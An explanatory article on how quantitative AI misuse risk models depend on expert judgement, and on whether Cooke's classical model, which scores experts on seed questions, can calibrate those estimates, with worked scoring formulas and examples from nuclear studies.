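# Expert estimates in AI risk models and the shortage of questions that could calibrate them

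## Why risk models ask experts, and what a seed question is

A risk model breaks a harmful scenario into quantities and probabilities that an analyst combines into an estimate of expected harm. The technique was developed in nuclear and aerospace engineering. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission split reactor accidents into smaller events, gave each event a probability, and used these to calculate the probability of the whole accident. Researchers have recently begun to build similar models for artificial intelligence, mostly for cases where people use AI systems to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also asks developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. But as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*,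 nobody has settled what those methods are.

Many of the numbers in AI risk models come from expert judgement. Other fields that depend on experts can check them with a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed in 1988. Alongside the questions they need answered, analysts ask the experts some questions whose answers can be looked up, then give more weight to the experts who did well on those. The method is now called Cooke's classical model. Whether it can work for AI depends on what kind of question an AI risk model needs experts to answer.

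### The risk equation

In its simplest form the calculation is one multiplication:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write this equation for each route of attack and add up the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the same three terms but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, because AI might draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. Each number a risk model needs is called a parameter.

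In an invented case, criminals make 200 attempts a year to extort money from hospitals by locking their computers. 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the hospital $2 million. Expected harm is 200 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $20 million a year. If the criminals get an AI system, make 300 attempts a year, and succeed 8% of the time, expected harm rises to $48 million a year, and the AI system accounts for the extra $28 million.

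The success probability is often itself a product of the probabilities of succeeding at each step. An attacker has to get into the network, avoid detection, reach the valuable machines and so on, and a failure at any step ends the attack. If there are five steps and each succeeds 55% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. At 60% per step, it succeeds nearly 8% of the time. So a difference of five percentage points on each step, which few experts would consider a large error, raises expected harm by more than half.

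Uplift is the change in a parameter when the people in the scenario have an AI system. In the hospital case, the uplift in success probability is three percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. It matters which of these an expert has in mind, because a factor of 1.6 would also raise a 50% chance to 80%, an increase of 30 percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) mainly uses the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, so 1.0 means no change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uplift in an attempt's chance of success from uplift in the number of attempts and uplift in targets, where attackers become able to reach larger or better-defended victims.

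The word "uplift" also has looser uses. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND have used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it only for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has sometimes used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. If an analyst asks a panel for "the uplift" without defining it, the experts may answer different questions.

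### Why several inputs have no data behind them

Jackson and colleagues sort the possible inputs to a risk model into experimental data, historical data and expert judgement. The experimental data are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. A good benchmark score is evidence that a system can do something, but poor evidence of how often a criminal using it would get past a real hospital's defences. Experiments that compare people with and without AI on the same task come closer to what the model needs, but they are expensive, and Murray and colleagues add that their results apply to one AI system and become outdated when developers release the next.

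Historical sources also disagree widely about how much damage an attack did, and databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether an AI system played any part. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion for the worldwide annual cost of cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. The larger figure covers the whole world and includes spending on defence, but it is still about thirty times the smaller one, and cybercrime is the best documented of the dangers that AI risk models cover.

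Estimating uplift is also difficult because it requires a value for the world without AI. For years, analysts could observe that value directly. Jackson and colleagues expect that to become impossible as attackers use AI in their routine work, often in ways outsiders cannot see. Eventually, they expect, the only way to estimate the no-AI baseline will be to recruit participants and withhold AI from some of them.

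Analysts who still write down the risk equation have to fill its gaps. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative assumptions for attack volumes, success probabilities and the effect of different ways of releasing a model. They recommend that a mature version replace these with better evidence, including estimates from a formal expert procedure. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to support any number.

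### Asking experts, and checking them

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say it suits quantities that scientists could measure in principle but not in practice, and for which they have related measurements to reason from. The toxicity of a new substance in humans is a good subject, because experts can reason from measurements in other organisms, for example. The speed of light is unsuitable because physicists can measure it, and the behaviour of a god is unsuitable because there are no relevant measurements. Colson and Cooke also relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. This is a concern for AI risk models, because the number of criminals who will take up a new tool depends almost entirely on human behaviour.

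In the classical model, each expert usually answers in the 5/50/95 format. The expert gives three values for each quantity, which the truth has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. An expert asked how many hospitals in some country will report an extortion attack next year might answer 20, 45 and 110. The middle number is the expert's median estimate. The outer two express how uncertain the expert is, because they imply a 90% chance that the truth lies between 20 and 110. Once an analyst has the true answers to a number of such questions, they can count how often the truth fell outside the expert's range. For an expert who judges uncertainty well, this should happen about one time in ten.

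An elicitation therefore has two sets of questions. A target question is one whose answer the risk model needs and nobody knows. A seed question, also called a calibration question, is one from the same field whose answer the analyst knows, or soon will, but the expert does not. The experts' scores on the seed questions determine their performance weights, which set how much each expert's answers to the target questions count in the combined estimate.

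Colson and Cooke describe a study of the North American Great Lakes that used both seed and target questions. The researchers wanted to know what invasive species that arrived on ocean-going ships had cost the region. They asked nine experts thirteen seed questions, on matters such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006 and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. Government agencies published those figures only after the interviews. The forty-one target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what the 2006 and 2025 figures would have been if the ships had never brought in the invasive species. The researchers needed experts because no agency will ever publish figures for lakes without those species.

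General-knowledge questions make poor seed questions. Experts are no better than other people at estimating the population of Venice, for example, and their answers to such questions do not predict how well they will judge quantities in their own field.

### Facts, future observations and conditional rates

A question can serve as a seed only if the analyst has, or will have, an answer to score against. Sometimes someone has already measured the quantity but the expert has not seen the result. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of confidential reports on past *Salmonella* outbreaks in Dutch provinces. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* used past changes in food prices as seeds, while its target questions were about future changes. If an expert has already come across a measured answer, the score may reflect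 memory rather than judgement.

Future observations avoid that problem, because nobody can look up the answer on the day of the interview. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel that meets in November to estimate vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will officially report in December. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of diseases caused by contaminated food, presents this kind of question as the model seed question. Hanea and Nane also rank it as the most desirable kind, if it comes from the same subject as the target questions. In practice, analysts often have to settle for facts already measured, or for a neighbouring subject. Questions about measured facts and future observations both resolve, meaning that analysts will have an observed answer against which to score the estimates.

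*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which tests whether AI systems can stand in for panels of human experts, separates ordinary forecasts from conditional rates, such as the chance that an attacker of given skill succeeds against a given target. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass can check the vote. The success rate for a class of attackers cannot be checked in this way, because it holds under assumptions about their skill, their tools and the defences they meet, and any single observed attack is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

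Suppose one expert says that an attacker of a certain skill would break into a certain kind of hospital network 5% of the time, and another says 40%. If one attack takes place and fails, the result barely separates them, because both thought failure was more likely. A success would favor the second expert, but it would still happen one time in twenty if the true rate were 5%, and it would favor a third expert who said 90% even more. The table gives the chance of each result at four possible rates. Its last column supposes that analysts somehow observe twenty comparable attacks.

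| Underlying success rate | Chance that a single attack succeeds | Chance that a single attack fails | Chance that exactly 2 of 20 attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 29% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 14% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 0.3% |

Two successes in twenty attacks all but rule out the 40% rate, but 5%, 10% and 20% remain plausible. Expected harm is proportional to the success rate, so the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Uplift is even harder to estimate. To tell a 5% rate from an 8% rate at the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), an analyst needs roughly a thousand attacks without the AI system and another thousand with it.

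Those attacks would also have to be alike, and real ones are not. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords. Criminals whose first hundred attempts fail will change the next one in response, and defenders adapt too, so the chance of success does not stay fixed. Measuring a rate requires controlled repetition, which is possible in a laboratory but mostly not outside it. For example, researchers can run an AI system on the same forty benchmark tasks and count its successes.

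Analysts also can't get round this by asking experts whether one particular attack will succeed. The classical model usually takes continuous quantities, and a yes-or-no outcome has no 5th or 95th percentile. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but Hanea and Nane report few applications of it and say that it needs many more seed questions.

Most parameters of AI risk models are conditional rates. Of the three terms in the hospital example, harm per success is the easiest to observe, because someone eventually totals the losses. Attempts per year could in principle be counted, if victims noticed and reported them all. The success probability is a rate. Estimating uplift makes all three terms depend on a hypothetical AI system. In the elicitations that Murray and colleagues describe, experts imagine a system for which a certain benchmark task is the hardest it can reliably solve, and they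 estimate the parameter for criminals who have that system. Nobody will observe the number of attackers in that hypothetical case, even though it is an ordinary count.

Performance weights need measured facts or future observations, so an analyst who wants them for an AI risk model has to score the experts on questions other than the ones the model depends on. In the classical model, the seed questions always differ somewhat from the target questions, and Hanea and Nane list among its main assumptions that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets. In the Great Lakes study the two were similar, since both concerned the same fish in the same lakes. It is much less obvious which seed questions would be that similar to a question about an attacker's chance of breaking into a hospital with the help of an AI system that does not exist yet.

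## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes how a typical study with the classical model runs. The analysts first try out the questions on one expert. They then bring the panel together to discuss the problem, explain the scoring and practise on about five seed questions. After that they interview each expert alone, for no more than half a day, because experts tire after about two hours. Most of these studies took one to three months of one person's time, including the time spent finding seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to write the seed questions with a couple of specialists, who then cannot sit on the panel, and to use the same format for the seed and target questions.

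### The calibration score

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values cut the possible answers to a question into four bins: below the 5% value, from there up to the median, from the median up to the 95% value, and above it. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should land in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst takes the true answers to N seed questions, counts how many landed in each bin, and divides by N to get four observed shares, s1 to s4. The calibration statistic measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones:

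statistic = 2N × [s1 ln(s1/0.05) + s2 ln(s2/0.45) + s3 ln(s3/0.45) + s4 ln(s4/0.05)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds zero. The sum in brackets is the relative information of the observed shares with respect to the expected ones. It is zero when the two sets of shares match exactly and grows as they diverge.

Even an expert who judges uncertainty perfectly will sometimes be unlucky, so the analyst needs to know how large a statistic luck could produce. If the expert's percentiles are right and the seeds are independent, then over many seeds the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because the shares in the four bins add up to 1 and only three of them can vary freely. The calibration score is the probability that luck alone would give a statistic at least as large as the expert's. A score near 1 means the answers fell about where the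 expert said they would, and a score near 0 means a mismatch this large would be very unlikely if the expert's percentiles were right.

Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. For A, the true answers land in the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. For B, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers fall outside the ranges that B expected to contain nine of them.

A: 20 × [0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2] = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83

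B: 20 × [0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6] = 15.0, which gives a score of 0.002

Cooke and Goossens use this probability to grade how well the data support each expert's probabilities. Statisticians normally use such a probability to decide whether to reject a hypothesis, but Cooke and Goossens stress that they are not rejecting any experts.

The score falls steeply as misses increase. The table gives the score for ten seed questions, with the answers spread as evenly across the bins as the number of misses allows.

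| Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Bin counts | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers can score lower than one whose ranges miss two, because ranges that never miss are probably too wide. A perfect score of 1 requires 5% of the answers to fall below the expert's ranges, 45% between the bottom of the range and the median, 45% between the median and the top, and 5% above. Ten answers can't be split that way, so the highest possible score on ten seed questions is 0.83. A perfect score takes at least twenty questions.

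The score also ignores distance, so a truth just above the expert's 95% value counts the same as one a thousand times higher. Cooke and his colleagues chose this deliberately, because seeds in one study may be in tonnes, days and bacteria per litre, and errors in different units cannot sensibly be added. But this choice has odd results. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give identical answers to ten seeds, except that four of the first expert's medians are exactly right. An answer equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, so the first expert's counts become 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39.

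### Information, weights and the combined estimate

Experts can be well calibrated and still not be much use, if their ranges are so wide that they rule out almost nothing. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If r1 to r4 are the shares of this interval that an expert's four bins cover, then

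information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r1) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r3) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r4)

and the expert's information score is the average over the seed questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 35, 50 and 65 scores about 0.8, and one who answers 44, 50 and 56 scores about 1.6. So doubling the score in this case means a range two and a half times narrower. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst does the same calculation on logarithms. Because the interval depends on what the other experts said, information scores from different studies are not comparable. They also don't depend on being right, apart from the true answer's effect on the interval. Experts can raise their own information score just by moving their values closer together.

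The weight is the product of the two scores, with a cut-off:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off, and otherwise 0

Suppose expert A has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.8, while expert B has scores of 0.0018 and 1.6. A's weight is 0.83 × 0.8 = 0.66 and B's is 0.0018 × 1.6 = 0.003, so B gets about 0.4% of the total weight despite being twice as informative. B would need an information score above 350 to match A, but Hanea and Nane found scores of only 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. Information therefore only matters between experts with similar calibration, as Cooke intended. Calibration scores usually differ enormously within a panel. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) looked at 33 studies from after 2006 and found that the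 ratio of the best expert's calibration score to the worst's had a geometric mean of 890,000.

The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Cooke calls the result the "decision maker", although it is a calculated distribution that the person making the decision can adopt. Averaging distributions rather than percentiles matters. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 80 and 90. Averaging their percentiles gives a range from 45 to 55, which both experts think very unlikely. Averaging their distributions gives a distribution with a peak in each expert's range. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of the 33 studies, averaging percentiles produced a combined estimate that a statistical test would reject as miscalibrated at the 5% level.

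The cut-off determines which experts receive any weight. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as a possible cut-off, builds the resulting decision maker, and scores it on the seed questions as if it were another expert on the panel. The analyst keeps the cut-off whose decision maker has the highest product of calibration and information. Often very few experts receive any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens collected, one expert received all of it. They tell clients alarmed by this that a weight of zero does not mean the expert was worthless, because other experts had already contributed the same knowledge, and that the study is more robust for having asked everyone. That may often be true, but the calculation does not check whether the experts with zero weight knew something that the others did not.

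In a common variant, analysts use the information score for each question separately, so experts who give a wide range on an unfamiliar question count for less on it. This variant scored higher than the basic one in 14 of the 33 studies and tied with it in many others.

### How many seeds it takes

With one seed question, an expert's calibration score can take only two values. If the truth lands in one of the two middle bins, the statistic is 2 ln(1/0.45) = 1.6 and the score is 0.66. If it lands in one of the two outer bins, the statistic is 2 ln(1/0.05) = 6.0 and the score is 0.11. A perfectly calibrated expert will score 0.11 one time in ten, and an expert whose 90% ranges are so narrow that they miss half the time will score 0.66 half the time, so one question is not enough to tell them apart.

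Ten seeds are much better, but they still let a lot of overconfidence through. Take 0.05 as the dividing line between acceptable and poor calibration, as many analysts do. Assume that the seeds are independent and that misses are equally likely on both sides. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible bin counts for ten seeds gives the following chances of scoring at least 0.05:

| How often the expert's 90% ranges really contain the truth | Chance of scoring at least 0.05 on ten seeds |
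|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 25% |

An expert who is wrong three times as often as they claim will usually pass. This is worrying for a risk model, where the estimate of harm often depends mostly on the upper end of a range.

The first row also shows that the chi-square distribution is only approximate here. If it were exact, a well-calibrated expert would score below 0.05 in 5% of cases, but the true figure is about 3%. Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic's distribution and found it "quite far" from chi-square for ten seeds but hardly distinguishable from it for 100. They conclude that analysts shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.83 and 0.39, and should treat the score as a rough sign of whether an expert is calibrated. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so an expert with 0.83 gets about twice the weight of an equally informative expert with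 0.39.

Early advice on the classical model was to use eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for studies with up to 35 target questions and a workshop of at least a day. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite the decision analyst Robert Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten. They also cite two critics of unequal weighting, Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that it would take 1,546 judgements, more than any study will ask for, to tell apart two experts whose calibration differs by 0.1. Proponents would answer that they do not need to detect such small differences, because the differences in real panels are huge. The studies in Colson and Cooke's collection used between 7 and 17 seeds, most often ten. The score also assumes that each seed is a separate piece of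 evidence. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that this assumption is often doubtful.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem guarantees that performance weights will beat a simple average, and that it is easy to invent examples where they don't. Whether performance weights do better on real panels is an empirical question.

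Experts are often badly calibrated, which is one reason to expect performance weights to do better than equal weights. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of the 322 experts in the older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review found that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 later studies were statistically accurate. But equal-weight averaging corrects a lot of this, because when overconfident experts disagree, the average of their distributions is wider than any one of them. In Cooke and Goossens's database, the equal-weight average had a better calibration score than the best single expert in 25 of the 45 panels. Performance weights therefore have to improve on an average that is already fairly well calibrated.

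The database comes from studies that Delft University of Technology ran or helped with, on subjects from volcanoes and chemical plants to option trading. It covers 521 experts and more than 67,000 probability distributions. Each of the 45 panels had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seeds. For each panel, Cooke and Goossens compared three estimates by the product of calibration and information: the performance-weighted combination, the equal-weight combination, and the best single expert. The performance-weighted combination beat both alternatives in 27 panels, and it tied with the best expert in the 15 panels where one expert got all the weight. The equal-weight combination scored highest in one panel, and the best expert in two.

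The panel closest to the concerns of AI risk models covered information security, with 13 experts and ten seed questions. Both combinations were well calibrated, with equal weights slightly ahead (0.80 against 0.71). Performance weights had the higher information score, 1.72 against 1.01, and so the higher product of the two scores, 1.22 against 0.72. This pattern is usual in the database, where the equal-weight combination is rarely badly wrong but has wide ranges.

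#### Testing on held-out seeds

The problem with this comparison is that the analysts chose the weights and tuned the cut-off to do well on the seed questions, then judged the result on the same questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen raised. The ideal test would use the target questions, but they rarely resolve.

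Clemen got around this by removing one seed, recomputing the weights from the others, predicting the removed seed, and repeating this for every seed. In 14 of the Delft studies, performance weights did better 9 times, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, then no significant difference in 40. Cooke disputes their numbers. For a study of space debris, for example, the database gives the performance-weighted combination a score of 0.25, while Lin and Cheng give 0.000006.

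Cooke's more interesting reply is that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. He makes this argument in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), and Colson and Cooke illustrate it with a coin. One expert says that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the two have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined chance of tails is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who said 80% looks four times as good on the remaining nine tosses and gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined chance of tails then falls to 32%, although the toss to be predicted is a tail. Removing a head does the same in reverse. Over all ten tosses, the weighted combination looks about a hundred times worse than the simple average, although the two are identical when all ten tosses are used to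 set the weights.

The bias in the example is real, but it arises only because a single observation can make one expert's weight four times the other's. Any study with few seed questions has that weakness, whether or not anyone removes a question to test it.

For their own test, Colson and Cooke split each study's seeds into a training set, which determined the weights, and a test set, on which they scored both combinations. They tried every possible split and based their main result on each study's average scores over the splits with 80% of the seeds in the training set. A study with ten seeds has 45 such splits, each with eight seeds for training and two for testing. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand. Adding 40 earlier studies, which Eggstaff and colleagues had analysed in a similar way, brought the total to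 54 out of 73.

However, the performance-weighted combination scored on average 3.4 times as high as the equal-weight one on the seeds that set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out seeds. The advantage on held-out seeds came entirely from information. There, the performance-weighted combinations had about three-quarters of the equal-weight ones' calibration score but twice their information score. On a scale from 0 to 100, that doubling is roughly the difference between a 90% range of 29 to 71 and one of 38 to 62.

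According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen had also found in 2008 that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated results. So Cooke and Clemen, his best-known critic, largely agree about what the method does to an estimate but disagree about whether it is worthwhile. An analyst who wants the narrowest range that the data can justify should prefer performance weights, while one who mostly fears a range that is too narrow has a decent argument for equal weights, at least on this evidence.

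The 80% split may also make performance weights look better than they are. A combination that gets one of two held-out answers outside its 90% range still has a calibration score of 0.19, so overconfidence lowers its score little, while its narrower ranges count in full. Colson and Cooke note that small test sets have little statistical power, and reply that this affects both combinations equally. Holding out half the seeds makes the calibration test stricter. Performance weights still won in 22 of the 33 studies, though luck alone would produce at least that many wins about 4% of the time.

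In their results, performance weights helped more when the panel contained a well-calibrated expert, while the numbers of experts and seeds made no visible difference. Performance weights beat equal weights by an average factor of 1.54 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 where it was below. In one study, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, equal weights did better at every training-set size, although performance weights had looked better on the full set of seeds.

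#### Are the differences between experts just luck?

Weighting experts by performance would be pointless if they were all equally good at judging uncertainty and their scores differed only by chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested this possibility, which they call the random expert hypothesis, on 49 studies. For each seed question, they randomly shuffled the panel's answers among its members, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mix of different people's answers. If a real expert is consistently overconfident, shuffling spreads the overconfident answers across the panel, so scrambled experts should differ less than real ones do. They repeated the shuffling many times to see how much variation chance alone would produce.

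Real experts differed far more than scrambled ones. The journal version, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (2020), used 530 experts and 580 seeds. It rejected the hypothesis that the differences between experts were due to chance, at significance levels between one in a million and one in a trillion, depending on the measure. This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others at judging uncertainty across seed questions. It doesn't show that the same experts are better on the target questions, because the test used only seeds.

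The 2020 paper also compared ways of producing a single best guess, which many risk models use. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of the equal-weight combination of their distributions was a 46% improvement, and taking the median of the performance-weighted combination was a 65% improvement. So most of the gain came from asking experts for distributions and averaging them, which an analyst can do without any seed questions.

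Most of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, who ran most of the studies themselves. Outside comparisons are small. Williams and colleagues ran one for a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, comparing equal weights, the classical model and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which experts first give their own judgements and then agree on a joint distribution in a facilitated discussion. All three did better than the individual experts, and the Sheffield method did best. The comparison used a single panel, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general.

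### Honest answers

Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to report what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if experts maximize their expected score by stating their true beliefs. The calibration score is not proper for individual questions, because it depends only on how many true values fall in each of the four bins. Over twenty questions, an expert could deliberately set one range far too high and another far too low, then make the other eighteen wide enough to contain the truth, with nine medians safely above it and nine safely below. The counts would be 1, 9, 9, 1, which is a perfect score, even though the expert believed none of the stated percentiles.

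Cooke replies that the rule is proper in the long run, for a whole set of answers. Suppose experts have given their values for a large number of questions and then learn how the analyst will score them. If they could change the percentages attached to those values (the 5%, 50% and 95%), they would do best to choose the percentages they really believe, on average. Cooke (2016) proves this in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, and the proof also shows why the model needs a cut-off. The calibration score of an expert who misstates their average beliefs tends to zero as questions accumulate, and the cut-off prevents a larger information score from making up for this.

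The proof only partly answers Clemen's objection. It applies in the limit of infinitely many independent questions, while real studies have ten or fifteen. It also concerns averages over questions, whereas Clemen asked about each one. But the trick with twenty questions requires the expert to know roughly where every answer lies, and an expert who knows that much could score very well by answering honestly.

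Colson and Cooke argue against the alternative of scoring each question with a proper rule and adding up the scores, because the total can miss errors in calibration. For example, an expert who says that a coin has a 50% chance of heads gets the same score on every toss, whether it lands heads or tails. The total is then the same after a hundred heads as after fifty heads and fifty tails, even though a hundred heads show that the expert was wrong about the coin.

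### When the weights depend on the seeds

The remaining objection is that different seed questions would have given different weights. Calleo attributes it to Clemen and to a 2011 study by Flandoli and colleagues. The table of scores for ten seeds supports it, since one more miss lowers an expert's score from 0.83 to 0.31, and a second lowers it to 0.10.

In one of Cooke and Goossens's own cases, a Dutch investment firm wanted to know the future rents of its properties. The seeds were sixteen published rent indices for large Dutch cities, and the experts were three portfolio managers and two risk analysts. One portfolio manager received all the weight. For eight of the sixteen seeds, removing that seed alone changed the combined distribution by about as much as the experts differed from one another. Each of those removals pushed a second manager's calibration score below a third manager's,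 which changed who was in the combination because the cut-off removes experts in order of calibration.

The same study is one of the few where the target questions resolved, and the analysts collected the actual rents a year later. On the sixteen seeds, the calibration score was 0.33 for the performance-weighted combination and 0.06 for the equal-weight one. On all 31 figures, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. Although the choice of experts was fragile, the performance-weighted combination still did far better than a simple average. The second comparison should be read with some caution because its weights came from the same 31 figures.

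Seed questions can also be bad. In the space debris study, the analysts asked how many tracked pieces of debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures, so they assumed steady growth, but the numbers jumped around at random. Cooke and Goossens count this as a failure, because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply to the seeds. Such a problem is easy to see after the study, but seeing it beforehand takes someone who knows the field well.

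Flandoli and colleagues compared the classical model with equal weights and their own scoring method on five data sets, holding out at least eight seeds each time. They generally found that the classical model's weights gave the best calibration. Cooke later examined their code and reported that it chose the cut-off incorrectly and mixed up the ordinary and logarithmic scales for information. Two of their cases could be recalculated with corrected code, and in both the performance weights did worse than first reported. In a study of eruptions at Vesuvius, the performance weights had scored slightly higher than equal weights (0.377 against 0.365), but after the correction they scored clearly lower (0.231 against 0.380).

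Cooke deals with unstable weights by measuring the instability in every study. Analysts routinely remove seeds and experts one at a time and recompute the combination, so the client can see how much the result changes. Colson and Cooke suggest adding the test on held-out seeds to the standard software. They say that if performance weights beat equal weights on the full set of seeds but lose on held-out ones, that could be a reason to use equal weights in that study. Cooke and Goossens had already told clients that there is no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the equal-weight combination is acceptably calibrated, which an analyst can only check by asking seed questions.

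## Where nuclear and climate studies found their seed questions

Nuclear risk analysts have less of an advantage over AI risk analysts in calibrating their experts than people commonly assume. In the 1990s a joint European and American project scored nuclear experts against measurements, but only on what happens to radioactive material after it escapes from a reactor. The project had no seed questions about how often reactors fail, and it left the experts' scores out of its final estimates.

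### NUREG-1150 did not score its experts

In an interview with Nane and Hanea (2021) in *Building on Foundations*, Cooke sorts nuclear expert studies into three generations. The first was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It published every expert's raw numbers, which showed how much they disagreed, but Cooke says its final distributions were chosen in a "rather inscrutable fashion". Second-generation studies recorded the experts' reasoning and gave every expert equal weight. The third generation, which Cooke took part in, added seed questions.

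NUREG-1150, the 1990 study in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed the risk of severe accidents at five US nuclear power plants, belongs to the second generation. Its analysts trained the experts in probability, interviewed them individually and averaged their probability distributions. They did not score the experts on seed questions, so nobody knows whether the experts' 90% ranges contained the true value nine times in ten.

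### What happens after radioactive material escapes

By 1990 the NRC and the European Commission each had a computer program that estimated the consequences of a reactor accident, from the spread of the radioactive plume to the number of cancers decades later. In 1991 they agreed to find out how uncertain the programs' inputs were. *Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes the eight panels that followed, with 68 experts in total, which answered about 1,900 questions between 1993 and 1996. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) reports that the project combined NUREG-1150's procedure with many elements of Cooke's classical model.

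The project asked experts only about physical quantities that could be measured, at least in principle, so the experts often did not estimate the programs' own parameters. For example, the programs calculate the width of a plume as a × x^b, where x is the distance from the reactor and a and b are numbers fitted to experiments. Atmospheric experts know how wide plumes get but have no intuition for a or b, so the analysts asked for the width at several distances and calculated a and b from the answers. The programs also divide soil into layers and need the rate at which material moves from each layer to the next. Cooke and Goossens report that even the institutes that built these soil models could not provide anyone able to give uncertainty ranges for those rates. The analysts asked instead how long half of the material would take to sink below each layer.

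*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) tabulates the scores of every panel that answered seed questions. The deposition panel appears twice because its experts answered separate seed questions on dry deposition, in which particles and gases settle on surfaces, and wet deposition, in which rain washes them out of the air.

| Subject | Experts scored | Seeds | Calibration of best expert | Calibration with performance weights | Calibration with equal weights |
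|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the plume | 8 | 23 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Dry deposition | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Wet deposition | 7 | 19 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
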